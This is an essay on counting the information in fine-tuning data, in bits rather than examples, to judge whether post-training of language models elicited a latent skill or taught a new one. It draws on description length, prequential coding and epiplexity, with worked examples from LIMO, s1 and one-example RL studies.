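# Counting bits rather than examples when judging whether fine-tuning taught a skill

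## Why the number of examples says little

Developers first pre-train a large language model to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across trillions of tokens of text. They then fine-tune it, which is the main part of post-training, on far less material, and afterwards it can often do things it could not do before. A small number of fine-tuning examples is only weak evidence that the model already had the underlying skill, because one example may carry less than a bit of information and another many thousands of bits. People tend to draw that conclusion when there are only a few hundred examples, or even one, because so little material could hardly have taught the skill, and they are often right.

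Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, call this argument the data view. Its best-known source is LIMA, a 2023 paper by Zhou and colleagues, who trained a pre-trained model to follow instructions well with 1,000 examples. They proposed that a model acquires nearly all its knowledge and capabilities in pre-training, and that later training mostly teaches it which format to use with users. Much of the argument's appeal comes from how few 1,000 examples are compared with the enormous pre-training set. But this comparison is a poor test of whether fine-tuning taught a skill, because pre-training covers everything from tax law to fan fiction, and a single skill might need only a tiny fraction as much data even if the model had to learn it from scratch.

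### The argument in use

Fine-tuning comes in two main forms. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers give the model demonstrations and train it to predict their tokens. A trace is a demonstration that includes the working as well as the answer. According to RLHF Book's *Lecture 2*, part of a course on post-training, SFT can be useful with as few as 1,000 to 10,000 good samples, and going up to millions of prompts often still brings strong gains. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model makes its own attempts at a task, a scoring rule rewards each attempt, and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. An episode is one complete attempt, ending in a reward. The pass rate is the probability that one attempt succeeds.

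Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LIMO*, used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to train a model on 817 worked solutions to hard mathematics problems. The model scored 57.1% on AIME, an American competition for strong secondary-school students. Earlier models trained by SFT on about a hundred times as much data had scored 6.5%. Ye and colleagues concluded that the model already had the mathematical knowledge and that fine-tuning only had to elicit it. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, explained their success with 1,000 traces the same way. They argued that pre-training had already supplied the ability to reason and that their fine-tuning "just activates it".

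The paper's own comparisons suggest that the number of examples is a poor guide to how much fine-tuning improves a model. A model trained on 1,000 traces selected for quality, difficulty and variety solved 15 of the 30 problems in AIME 2024. With 1,000 traces picked at random, the model solved 11. With 1,000 spread evenly over subjects regardless of difficulty, it solved 8, the same as its reported score before this training. With the full pool of 59,000 traces, it solved 16, one more than with the selected 1,000. A 30-problem test is noisy, but the three sets of 1,000 produced results ranging from no visible gain to nearly the gain from the full pool.

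The RL cases are more extreme. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a small mathematics model on a single problem. Its score on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, matching the result of training on 1,209 problems. They take this as evidence that base models (models fresh from pre-training) already reason well. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that training on one well-chosen mathematics problem also improved results in physics, chemistry and biology.

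Training on one problem can still involve many episodes, however. Wang and colleagues filled each batch with 128 copies of the problem and sampled eight responses to each copy, so every training step used 1,024 scored attempts. On one of their problems, the model began to overfit only after about 1,400 steps, or roughly 1.4 million attempts. The paper has better evidence for their reading than the number of problems. Before training, the model could already solve nearly all of that problem, failing mostly at a final cube root. And when they removed the reward and trained only with a term that encourages varied output, the MATH500 score still rose by 27.4 points. Training that carries no information about which answers are right can hardly have taught the model mathematics, however many problems it uses.

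Nathan Lambert, who wrote the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), generalises the inference in the Interconnects essay *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*. Lambert argues that post-training extracts and amplifies valuable behaviours already present in the base model. Lambert compares post-training to Formula 1, where a team starts the season with a new chassis and engine, then gains more from months of work on aerodynamics than from the new chassis.

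Lambert notes that people who think post-training teaches specific skills usually cite very large SFT sets such as OpenMathInstruct 2, which kept improving models' mathematics up to 14.3 million instructions. He replies that most of that improvement came at the start of training, and that a few thousand RL prompts now take a model far beyond it on the same kind of problem. Developers once tried to teach mathematics with millions of supervised samples, and Lambert treats this contrast as the strongest endorsement of the rival elicitation theory.

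But a supervised sample and an RL prompt are different units, because a sample is one demonstration and a prompt is a problem that the model attempts many times. In one set of experiments in *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines, about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each came to about 320,000 episodes. Lambert's contrast may well hold when measured in bits, since a pass-or-fail episode yields at most one bit, as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) explains, while a written solution can yield hundreds. The contrast would then depend on the number of bits, not on the comparison of thousands with millions.

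Lambert's position is also less categorical than the headline theory. In the Interconnects essay, he grants that post-training can add new skills, but says the hard part is knowing when a skill is entirely new, and suggests that it is often safer to assume the model encountered it in pre-training. That assumption is a sensible default for planning a training run, but it gives little help in judging a particular skill in a particular model.

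### Why evaluators need the distinction

Here, elicitation means fine-tuning that brings out a skill the model could already nearly perform. Teaching means fine-tuning that adds structure that the skill requires and the model lacked. A single training run can do some of each.

Whether fine-tuning taught a skill or brought out a latent one matters most to people who test models for dangerous skills before release. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*. Someone with limited resources may be able to bring out a latent skill with very little data and computation, but the barrier is higher and more predictable if they must teach it. Models with and without the latent skill can score identically before fine-tuning, so a failed test doesn't show which kind a model is. *Bits That Count*, a related study, reports that when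 a model already has a capability, a few bits in a single example can often unlock a large share of its best performance.

Such an attempt can take little computing time. Muennighoff and colleagues needed 26 minutes on 16 high-end graphics processors. LoRA, a fine-tuning method that freezes the model and trains a small added set of parameters, reduces the resources needed further. It replaces each weight matrix W with W + γBA, where γ is a constant and B and A are thin matrices with far fewer entries than W. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has about 16.8 million entries, while the smallest possible B and A have 8,192 between them. Thinking Machines estimates that LoRA also takes a little over two-thirds as much computation per pass as ordinary fine-tuning.

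Suppose an evaluator fine-tunes a model on 1,000 examples, sees a dangerous skill appear, and reports that the model had it all along. If the examples were long traces from a much stronger model, they may have supplied much of the skill. The evaluator would then have underestimated how hard it is to get the skill from the model without such traces. An evaluator could also make the opposite mistake, reporting that a skill had to be taught because it took 50,000 examples, even though each example carried a fraction of a bit and the whole set held less information than a few pages of text.

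### Measuring text in bits

To avoid both mistakes, we need to measure how much information an example supplies. A bit is the information gained by learning which of two equally likely outcomes occurred, such as whether a fair coin landed heads or tails. Learning which of eight equally likely horses won a race gives three bits, because three yes-or-no answers are enough to identify the winner.

When outcomes are not equally likely, the measure is code length, also called surprisal, which is the number of bits needed to encode an outcome. It equals −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model assigned to that outcome. An outcome with probability 1/8 takes three bits, one with probability 0.9 takes about 0.15 bits, and one with probability 0.01 takes about 6.6 bits.

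Entropy is the average code length when outcomes occur with exactly the probabilities P that the code assumes:

H(P) = −Σ P(x) log₂ P(x)

Suppose a token is A half the time, B a quarter of the time and C a quarter of the time. The code lengths are 1, 2 and 2 bits, and the entropy is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.5 bits.

Cross-entropy is the average when outcomes follow P but the predictions come from some other distribution Q:

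H(P, Q) = −Σ P(x) log₂ Q(x)

Suppose A occurs half the time and B and C a quarter of the time each, but a model gives A a probability of 1/4, B 1/4 and C 1/2. The code lengths are then 2, 2 and 1 bits, and the average is 0.5 × 2 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 1 = 1.75 bits. This is a quarter of a bit more than the entropy of 1.5 bits because the model's probabilities are wrong. No set of predicted probabilities can bring the average below the entropy.

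Cross-entropy is also the loss that developers minimise in pre-training and SFT. At each position in a text, the model gives a probability to every possible next token, and the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually comes next. Donoway and colleagues spell out that this loss is the token's code length. Suppose a text has three tokens, and the model gives them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/16 as it reaches each one. The losses are 1, 2 and 4 bits, which add up to 7. The probability that the model gives to the whole text is the product, 1/128, and −log₂(1/128) is also 7. The same holds for a text of any length, because logarithms turn products into sums. So a model's total loss on a text, in base 2, is the length of that text in bits for that model. Two people who both have the model could use it to compress the text to about that size and recover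 it exactly.

Training software usually reports the average loss per token in nats, which use the natural logarithm. Dividing by ln 2, about 0.693, converts nats to bits. An average loss of 0.35 nats is about 0.505 bits per token, so a demonstration of 5,000 tokens at that loss contains about 2,500 bits.

The same demonstration can contain many bits for one model and few for another, so a statement about how much it contains is incomplete unless it names the model. A model that spread its probability evenly over a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 tokens would need about 16 bits per token. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative roughly estimates that knowing how common each token is would cut that to about 11 bits, and that a model well into pre-training needs only about 3. Thinking Machines puts the usual loss on language-model datasets lower, at around 1 bit per token, though it varies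 with the dataset and the size of the model.

### Two datasets of 1,000 examples

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 multiple-choice questions with four options each, and the training loss covers only the letter of the correct answer. A model that guesses uniformly gives each letter a probability of 1/4, so its loss is two bits per label and 2,000 bits for the whole set. That is 250 bytes, about the size of a short text message. A model that already gives the right letter a probability of 0.7 has a loss of about 0.51 bits per label, or about 515 bits in total. A model that is confidently wrong could have a loss above 2,000 bits, but the labels still hold at most 2,000 bits of information, because anyone can write down 1,000 choices among four letters in that many bits without using a model.

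If a model's loss averages half a bit per token on 1,000 traces of 5,000 tokens each, each trace comes to 2,500 bits and the whole set to 2.5 million bits, or about 312 kilobytes. The trace length is realistic, since the 1,000 examples in *s1* total about 4.7 million tokens. The half bit is an assumption, and a real case would require measuring the loss with the model in question.

Both datasets would be reported in a paper as "1,000 examples", but the second contains 1,250 times as many bits, and one of its traces contains more than all 1,000 multiple-choice labels. If a model picks up a complicated skill after fine-tuning on the labels, there is a good case that most of the skill was already in the model, because 2,000 bits can specify little of it. Making the same claim about a model fine-tuned on the traces would require further argument.

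The bit count doesn't show that the traces taught the skill either. Their 2.5 million bits include every unpredictable choice of wording, variable name and detour, and much of that may have nothing to do with the skill. Thinking Machines describe the total first-pass loss as an upper bound on the bits needed to memorise a dataset, and a model needs fewer bits than that to do better on new examples. Whether 2.5 million bits is a lot depends on how many bits it would take to describe the missing part of the skill to someone who already has the model.

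## Compare the bits supplied with the bits the skill needs

The length in bits of the shortest complete description of a skill, for someone who already has the model, is the skill's description length. Training that supplies fewer bits than a learner without the skill would need cannot have taught all of it. In steps:

1. Define the skill as a score on a task, such as solving 90% of grade-school mathematics problems. Its description length given a model is the length of the shortest program that reaches this score when the program can use the model.
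2. A fine-tuning run provides one such program. Anyone with the original model, the training code and the training data can repeat the run and get the fine-tuned model. If the data take B bits to encode and the code takes c bits, the description length of the skill given the model is at most B + c.
3. Suppose a learner without the skill would need at least R bits to reach the same score.
4. If B + c is less than R, the model was not such a learner. It already held at least R − (B + c) bits of what the skill requires.

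If a skill needs R = 50,000 bits, and fine-tuning supplies 2,000 bits in labels and 3,000 in code, the model must have held at least 45,000 bits beforehand. The training code is usually the same for every skill, so an evaluator can treat it as something every learner has and leave its bits, c, out of the sum.

The number of bits supplied strictly limits what training can teach, because there are only so many short messages. A 2,000-bit message can take at most 2^2,000 values, so training on it can leave a given model in at most 2^2,000 states. Suppose the skill is knowing a codebook that randomly assigns one of 1,024 symbols to each of 1,000 words. Each word takes 10 bits, so there are 2^10,000 possible codebooks. If the model existed before anyone drew the codebook, 2,000 bits of training could fully teach it at most one codebook in every 2^8,000. A model that reproduces the whole codebook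 after such training was almost certainly exposed to it before. In *Algorithmic Information Theory*, Grünwald and Vitányi (2008) use a similar count to show that fewer than one string in 2^k can be compressed by more than k bits.

### Describing a skill to someone who has the model

The theory behind step 1 uses Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that prints a given string of bits and stops. A million ones in a row have low complexity, because a short loop prints them, while a million coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits. Conditional Kolmogorov complexity, K(x|y), is the length of the shortest program that prints x given y as input. In *Around Kolmogorov complexity*, Shen (2015) compares this to sending x to a friend who already knows a similar string y, which allows a shorter message.

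Vergara-Browne and colleagues extend the idea from strings to tasks. For a task T, a target score δ and a model with weights θ, they define

C(T_δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on T when it has access to θ

C(T_δ) is the same quantity without the model. The paper uses the difference, C(T_δ) − C(T_δ | θ), to measure how much information the model contains about the task. The definition has to include the target score because any program that reaches a high score also reaches every lower one, and a much shorter program may be enough for a lower score.

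A training set also contains material that has nothing to do with the skill, and a two-part description separates the two. The first part describes a rule H, and the second describes whatever the rule leaves unexplained in the data x:

L(x) = min over H of [L(H) − log₂ P(x | H)]

Suppose the data are 1,000 products of three-digit numbers, with mistakes in 20 of the printed answers. Listing the answers takes about 20 bits each, or 20,000 bits in total. A program for multiplication might take 1,400 bits. Each mistake then takes about 10 bits to identify which answer is wrong and 20 to give the printed value, which adds 600 bits and brings the total to 2,000. Only the program's 1,400 bits help with new problems. To reproduce the list, someone who already knows how to multiply needs just the other 600 bits and a brief instruction to multiply. *Meaningful Information* sets out the general result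 that the shortest description of any object can take this two-part form, with one part describing a machine and the other a program for it to run.

### Why there is an upper bound but no exact figure

The length of any program that reaches the target score is an upper bound on the description length. Proving that the program is the shortest requires ruling out every shorter one. There are finitely many, but some run for a very long time, and no general method can tell whether a program that is still running will ever stop. Shen shows that one can approach the true value from above by trying all short programs and allowing them more and more time. The estimate can only fall, but we have no general way to tell when it has reached the true value.

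No program can compute the complexity of every string. Suppose one could. A slightly longer program could then search for the first string with complexity above a billion bits and print it. This longer program might take a few thousand bits, including the 30 or so needed to write the number one billion. It would therefore describe the string in a few thousand bits, which contradicts the string having a complexity above a billion bits.

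Lower bounds are even harder to obtain. Any formal system of mathematics that proves only true statements has a complexity limit that it cannot prove any particular string exceeds. Shen puts this limit at no more than roughly 100,000 bits for most natural choices. A string of a million coin tosses almost certainly exceeds it, but nobody could prove this for a particular string.

This matters because R in step 3 is a lower bound. R is safe for the codebook because the claim concerns a random draw and holds for nearly every codebook. For a skill such as planning a chemical synthesis, nobody can prove a large R, so it has to come from judgement or from attempts to teach the skill to learners that lack it. Vergara-Browne and colleagues had the same difficulty. They could not estimate C(T_δ), so they could not measure how much information their models contained about any task. They tested Olmo3-7B,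 an open model with 7 billion parameters, on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Their best score was 1.1% with random weights and 67.6% after pre-training. This suggests that a learner starting from nothing needs a great many bits, but it doesn't show how many.

The choice of programming language also affects the count. Grünwald and Vitányi explain that complexities in any two general-purpose languages differ by at most a constant, because a program in one language can include a translator for the other. That constant can matter when the whole description is short. Vergara-Browne and colleagues use Python and treat its libraries as free, so a solution that someone hid in a library would not be counted. A difference of a few hundred bits between B and R is therefore too small to support a conclusion, but a hundredfold difference is probably enough.

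### Few bits are informative and many bits are not

On GSM8K, the pre-trained models that Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested scored between 2.6% and 29.6%. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised Olmo3-32B, the largest of them, to 72.2%. Much of that length may be overhead, because the scripts for their prompt-based programs take 3,704 bits each. If this program was one of them, its prompt took only about 650 bits. The understanding of English, the arithmetic and the planning that these problems require could hardly fit into 650 bits, or even 4,358, so Olmo3-32B must already have had nearly all of these abilities.

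The full training set for the same task comes to about 30 million bits, but the short program shows that most of the improvement did not need them. An evaluator who had seen only a run on the full set might have concluded from its size that it taught the model mathematics. A training set can repeat one lesson thousands of times in different words, and it can contain a lot of material that the model already knows or will never use. So a small B can show that the skill was nearly present, while a large B is compatible with both elicitation and teaching.

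The conclusion applies only to the score the short program reached. Vergara-Browne and colleagues needed about 1.2 million bits to get Olmo3-32B to 78.4%, about 275 times as many as the short program used, for another six points. The model may have lacked whatever those six points require, or there may be a much shorter program that nobody has found.

Their results for SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, show how loose an upper bound can be. Its GSM8K score levelled off only when the programs reached about 50 billion bits, roughly the size of the whole model at 16 bits per parameter. But those weights were produced by training on the dataset of about 30 million bits, so a program containing the data and the training code could in principle rebuild them at less than a thousandth of the length.

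An evaluator who sees a skill appear after a fine-tuning run that supplied many bits can look for a way to reach the same score with fewer. If a brief prompt or a few short examples also work, the model nearly had the skill already and the long run was unnecessary. If the search fails, the evaluator still can't tell whether the run taught the skill, because they may have missed a prompt or set of examples that would have worked.

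### Long multiplication as an example

Suppose a model usually gets 48,317 × 90,562 and similar problems wrong when it has to answer immediately. An evaluator adds two sentences to the prompt: "Work out the product by long multiplication. Write one line for each digit of the second number, then add the lines." If the model now gets nearly every problem right, the length of those two sentences is an upper bound on the description length of the skill given the model. Their 116 characters take 928 bits at eight bits per character, and perhaps 100 bits when encoded with the model's predictions. The model must already have encoded what long multiplication is and how to carry it out.

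A program can provide a bound for a different kind of learner, one that can follow Python exactly but has never met a method for multiplying long numbers. This function takes two lists of digits, units first, and returns the digits of the product in the same order:

```
def m(a,b):
 r=[0]*(len(a)+len(b))
 for i,x in enumerate(a):
  for j,y in enumerate(b):
   r[i+j]+=x*y
 for k in range(len(r)-1):
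  r[k+1]+=r[k]//10
  r[k]%=10
 return r
```

The function has 169 characters, or 1,352 bits. Python supplies single-digit products and addition, and the function supplies the rest of the method. For this learner, R cannot exceed 1,352 bits.

Describing the method for multiplication takes fewer bits than the 2,000 in 1,000 four-option labels. So if a model that could already follow instructions learned to multiply reliably from 2,000 bits of training, the budget argument could not show that it knew the method beforehand, because the whole method would have fit within those bits. Training on multiple-choice letters might be a hopeless way to teach the method, but the budget argument doesn't cover how well training works. The argument is much stronger for skills that rest on thousands of separate facts than for compact procedures such as multiplication.

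R also depends on what the model can already do. A model that cannot keep digits in order or follow a loop would need far more than 1,352 bits. Donoway and colleagues report that when they first taught a model a component skill, such as multiplication written with operators, the information it needed for the target task fell by a factor of about 10 to 100, even though the task itself had not changed.

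### How much one label can carry

The budget argument requires a limit on how many bits each example supplies, and Donoway and colleagues appear to deny that there is one. They call the belief that a binary label provides at most one bit a common confusion. They reason that if a learner starts with m equally likely rules and one label eliminates all but one of them, its uncertainty falls by log₂ m bits. They conclude that the mutual information between the label Y and the rule h can be as large as log₂ m even when the entropy of the label is small. If that were right, 1,000 binary labels could supply far more than 1,000 bits, and a small label count would not show that fine-tuning supplied too few bits to teach the skill.

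Mutual information is the average amount by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. It satisfies

I(Y; h) = H(Y) − H(Y | h) ≤ H(Y)

because H(Y | h), the uncertainty about the label that remains once the rule is known, cannot be negative. A binary label has an entropy of at most one bit, so on average it provides at most one bit about the rule, however many rules there are. The claim about mutual information is therefore wrong.

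The formal version of the claim, Proposition 5.2, avoids a contradiction only in a special case. It covers m equally likely rules and k possible labels, and it sets two conditions:

- (i) Exactly one rule predicts the label that the learner observes.
- (ii) Each possible label has the same number of rules predicting it, namely m/k.

Condition (ii) means that m/k rules predict the observed label, and condition (i) means that only one does. Both hold only if there are exactly as many rules as labels (m = k). Then log₂ m = log₂ k, and the label carries no more than its own entropy. With eight rules and two labels, four rules predict each label, so seeing the label leaves four rules and reduces the uncertainty from three bits to two. Identifying one of eight evenly spread rules in a single step would require eight possible labels, each carrying three bits.

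Donoway and colleagues largely concede this in the paper's appendix, where they explain that the label contributes log₂ k bits, which equals log₂ m only when k = m. They also say in a footnote that a model cannot extract more information from a training set than the set contains. The mistake therefore does little harm to excess description length, their measure of how much a model absorbs from its training data.

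Part of their claim holds if the labels are uneven. Suppose there are 1,024 equally likely rules, and for some question one rule gives the label "yes" while the other 1,023 give "no". A "yes" has a probability of 1/1,024, so its code length is 10 bits, and it identifies the rule. With m equally likely rules, a binary label can therefore carry log₂ m bits. But 1,023 times out of 1,024 the label is "no", which carries about 0.0014 bits and eliminates one rule, so the average is about 0.011 bits per label. The best possible question splits the rules in half and yields one bit every time, so finding the right rule among 1,024 takes at least 10 binary labels on average.

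The proposition's more general limit, that one example can contribute at most the smaller of log₂ k and log₂ m bits, also holds only on average. The rare "yes" contributes 10 bits even though log₂ k is 1. An evaluator who allows one bit for every binary label may therefore miscount such cases. Adding up the code lengths of the actual labels counts them correctly.

A teacher who knows the rule can also supply bits by choosing the question. Searching through 1,024 questions for the one with the answer "yes" can add up to 10 bits, which should be included in the total. The amounts are usually modest. *s1* selected 1,000 traces from a pool of 59,000, a choice that can carry at most about 7,300 bits, while the traces themselves may contain millions.

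Donoway and colleagues are right that a small amount of information can produce a large improvement. Suppose a model assigns equal probability to two rules that disagree on every question. One label identifies the correct rule and supplies one bit. Without that label, a model that never updated would lose one bit on each of the next 1,000 questions, so the label saves 1,000 bits of loss. This is possible because both rules were already in the model.

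### Skill that comes from computation

Self-play is a harder problem for the budget argument. AlphaZero, a game-playing system from DeepMind, learned chess by playing itself, without any human games. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) note in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that the rules of chess fit in a few hundred bytes and that a short program can implement the training algorithm. The trained network has tens of millions of parameters and plays better than any human. So a few thousand bits from outside were enough to produce a skill that the untrained network did not have.

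The inequality in step 4 still holds, but only because R is tiny as well. Given unlimited time, a short program called minimax can play chess perfectly by following every line of play to its end, so a learner that can run programs needs only a few thousand bits to describe perfect chess. But the skill wasn't nearly present just because few bits were missing. To reach superhuman chess, the untrained network needed thousands of hours of computation on specialised processors as well as those few thousand bits.

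Classical information theory has no place for this distance. In Kolmogorov's version, K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + c, which means that running a program f on data x cannot add more information than the program itself contains, apart from a constant. Finzi and colleagues argue that results like this mislead people about learning because they assume an observer with unlimited computation. Their alternative is a two-part description with a time limit. Among all programs P that run within time T, they take the one that minimises

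|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

where |P| is the program's length and the second term is the average number of bits needed to encode the data X with its predictions. They call |P| for the winning program the epiplexity of the data. It measures the structure that an observer with that much time can extract. The second term is the time-bounded entropy, which covers everything that still looks random to such an observer.

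One experiment trained language models to predict how a row of 64 cells, each either 0 or 1, would look after 48 steps. At each step, a fixed rule updates every cell based on its own state and those of its two neighbours. Eight bits are enough to specify the rule. With rule 15, the models soon predicted perfectly and had little to learn. With rule 30, they made no progress because the result looked random to them. With rule 54, they kept improving and learned a lot of structure. The programs that generated the three datasets had the same length and used the same amount of computation, so program length was almost useless for predicting how much a model could learn from the output.

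In a further experiment with rule 54, some models had to predict the final row directly, while others wrote out intermediate rows first. With little computation, the direct models did better, and they appeared to learn an increasingly long list of patterns and how these interact. Past a certain amount of computation, the models that wrote out the steps suddenly did better with a much shorter description, probably because they could apply the simple rule over and over. Similarly, a model allowed to write out its working can do long multiplication with a short method, while one that must answer at once may need a far longer description of the same skill.

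Other work reaches similar conclusions. *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026) discusses epiplexity alongside an earlier measure, predictive V-information, and notes that computation can make hidden structure usable for a limited observer without adding information in the classical sense. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) applies epiplexity to market simulators. Simulated crises can teach a risk model something new, but the measured information in them can fall sharply if the model also receives the simulator's code.

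We can repair the budget argument by counting computation as well as bits. A run that supplied B bits and used T computation shows that the model was within B bits and T computation of the skill. When both are small, the skill was nearly present in the ordinary sense. Brief supervised fine-tuning on a few hundred short labels usually fits this description, because it doesn't search the way self-play does. When B is small but T is large, the run may have built structure that the model lacked, which counts as teaching even though almost none of the information came from outside.

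Long reinforcement learning runs with an automatic checker are the fine-tuning closest to self-play. In the one-problem experiment by Wang and colleagues, for example, T was large, so the small B is weak evidence that the model could already reason. Tests of the model before the run avoid this weakness because they don't depend on how much computation the run used.

*Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* notes that resource-limited versions of Kolmogorov complexity lack some of the elegant properties of the original. For example, without a time limit, a description of a function can also describe its inverse with at most a constant number of extra bits, because a program can try every input until the output matches. This fails with a time limit, since multiplying two large primes is quick but recovering them from their product may take too long. So the length of a training program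 gives little guidance on how many bits a learner with limited computation would need, and an estimate of R has to include how much computation that learner may use.

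## Count the bits in a set of demonstrations

For SFT data, an evaluator can get B, the number of bits supplied, from the training run itself. The measure is the prequential code length, which is the total code length of a dataset when we encode each example before the model trains on it. The procedure has four steps:

1. Fix the starting model, the order of the examples and the training settings, including the learning rate, the batch size and the random seed.
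2. Decide which tokens to score. Usually these are the trace and the answer, but not the question.
3. Record the model's total loss on the scored tokens of the first example, then train on that example. Do the same for the second example, and so on.
4. Stop recording after one pass through the data, convert the losses to bits and add them up.

As a formula, this is

L = Σ −log₂ pᵢ₋₁(yᵢ | xᵢ)

where xᵢ is the i-th question, yᵢ is its trace and answer, and pᵢ₋₁ gives the probabilities of the model after it has trained on the first i − 1 examples. If training uses batches, the model scores the whole batch before the update. Donoway and colleagues point out that the total depends somewhat on the order of the examples, so comparisons between runs should use the same order or an average over several.

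An ordinary training log contains most of the data needed to count the bits. Muennighoff and colleagues trained on their 1,000 traces for five passes in batches of 16, which took 315 updates, so the first 63 updates cover the first pass. If one of those batches has 75,000 scored tokens and an average logged loss of 0.40 nats per token, its total loss is 30,000 nats, or about 43,300 bits. Adding the totals for all 63 batches gives the figure for the dataset.

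Later passes don't count because the model has already trained on the examples. If it had memorised the whole set, its loss would be near zero and the set would appear to contain almost no information. Finzi and colleagues note that the losses recorded during the first pass are effectively test losses.

The evaluator also has to count only the tokens that the model trained on, which may be fewer than the dataset contains. When Muennighoff and colleagues limited training sequences to 4,096 tokens, they cut 74% of their traces short, often before the answer. That model scored 30.0% on AIME 2024, compared with 50.0% for the model trained on complete traces.

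### Why the total is the length of a real message

Suppose Alice has the full dataset and Bob has only the questions. They start with identical copies of the model and agree on the training settings and the random seed. Alice wants to send Bob the traces in as few bits as possible.

Alice encodes the first trace using the probabilities the starting model gives to its tokens. Bob has the same model, so he can compute the same probabilities and decode the trace. Both then train their copies on it. They make the same update, so their copies stay identical, and Alice can use the updated model to encode the second trace. They continue until Bob has the whole dataset. The message is as long as the sum of the recorded losses, to within about one bit for the entire set.

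If the first four traces take 3,000, 2,500, 2,200 and 2,000 bits, Alice sends 9,700 bits. If they had both kept the starting model throughout and each trace had taken 3,000 bits, she would have sent 12,000. She saves 2,300 bits because the model learned from the earlier traces.

The story also explains why the loss on each trace must be measured before the model trains on it. Bob needs the trace to produce the updated model, so he can't use that model to decode the trace. Extra passes add no bits, because once Bob has all the traces, he and Alice can train on them any number of times without exchanging more data.

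Bob ends up with the fine-tuned model without Alice sending him any weights. Sending the weights of a 32-billion-parameter model at 16 bits each would take 512 billion bits. The prequential code length can therefore serve as B in the budget argument, with c covering the training code and settings, and the questions requiring additional bits.

To send an actual message, two computers would have to do exactly the same arithmetic. Muennighoff and colleagues found that changing the batch size or how the work was split between processors could change a model's output, even with the same random seed. This doesn't matter to an evaluator, who only needs the message's length.

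Any scheme that Alice and Bob could follow gives a valid upper bound, so the evaluator can try several and keep the one that takes the fewest bits. If the evaluator chooses among 16 combinations of settings, Alice needs only four more bits to tell Bob which one she used.

### Where the method comes from

Jorma Rissanen introduced the minimum description length principle in 1978. It holds that the best explanation of data is the one that gives the shortest description of them (*Minimum Description Length Revisited*, 2019). In 1984 A. P. Dawid proposed judging a statistical method by how well it predicts each observation from the earlier ones, and called this "prequential", from "predictive" and "sequential". The usual source for the corresponding code is a paper Rissanen published the same year.

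Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, applied the prequential code to deep neural networks on datasets including MNIST, which has 60,000 training images of handwritten digits. Sending the labels without a model takes about 199,000 bits, while sending a trained network's weights at full precision would take over 8.6 million. With the prequential code, the labels took 4,100 bits, and the network correctly classified 99.5% of new digits.

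Blier and Ollivier retrained their networks only at certain points and encoded the labels in between as a block. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) explains that the exact version would require training a new network from scratch for every example. Fine-tuning usually avoids this retraining because each update continues from the previous one, so an ordinary first pass is already a valid code. Retraining on all the earlier examples at each stage might give a shorter code.

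In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) used the code to study probes. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property, such as a word's part of speech, from a language model's internal activity. In one layer, a probe recovered real parts of speech with 93.7% accuracy. It scored 96.3% on a control task in which each word had a randomly chosen tag, because it could memorise the tags. The code lengths were 173,000 bits for the real tags and 302,000 for the random ones, which showed that the random tags were harder to learn even though accuracy on them was higher. Researchers still use this kind of probe, for example in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026).

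Blier and Ollivier also argued informally that the prequential code must contain a description of the trained network, since Bob can reconstruct it. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) proves a version of this. Its theorem shows that the regret, roughly the extra bits the code uses because the model is still learning, is an upper bound on a description length for the trained parameters.

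### Four small reasoning datasets

Four studies fine-tuned 32-billion-parameter models from Alibaba's open Qwen2.5 family on between 20 and 1,000 reasoning traces each. Ye and colleagues used 817 examples, and Muennighoff and colleagues used 1,000. In the third study, *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs*, 29 traces from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 were enough to recover what the abstract calls "substantial reasoning performance".

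The smallest set comes from Du, Kisačanin and colleagues (2025), in *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation*. They trained a base model on 20 traces from the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview and tested it on 256 recent competition problems. It solved 17.1% of them on an average attempt. They compared this with 11.7% for Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct, a mathematics model more than twice the size. Because these are different models, the gap doesn't measure how much the training helped. A closer comparison is the base model with the same 20 traces in its prompt, which solved 5.4%.

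The estimates below assume an average loss of half a bit per token over the first pass. A true loss of a quarter of a bit would halve the totals, and a loss of one bit would double them.

| Traces | Starting model | Result | Average trace length | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 817 | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | AIME 2024 score rose from 16.5% to 57.1% | 4,700 tokens (assumed) | 1.9 million bits |
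| 1,000 | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | AIME 2024 score rose from 26.7% to 50.0% | about 4,700 tokens | 2.4 million bits |
| 29 | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | "Substantial" performance recovered | 4,700 tokens (assumed) | 68,000 bits |
| 20 | Qwen2.5-32B | 17.1% on 256 problems, against 5.4% with the traces in the prompt | about 3,600 tokens | 36,000 bits |

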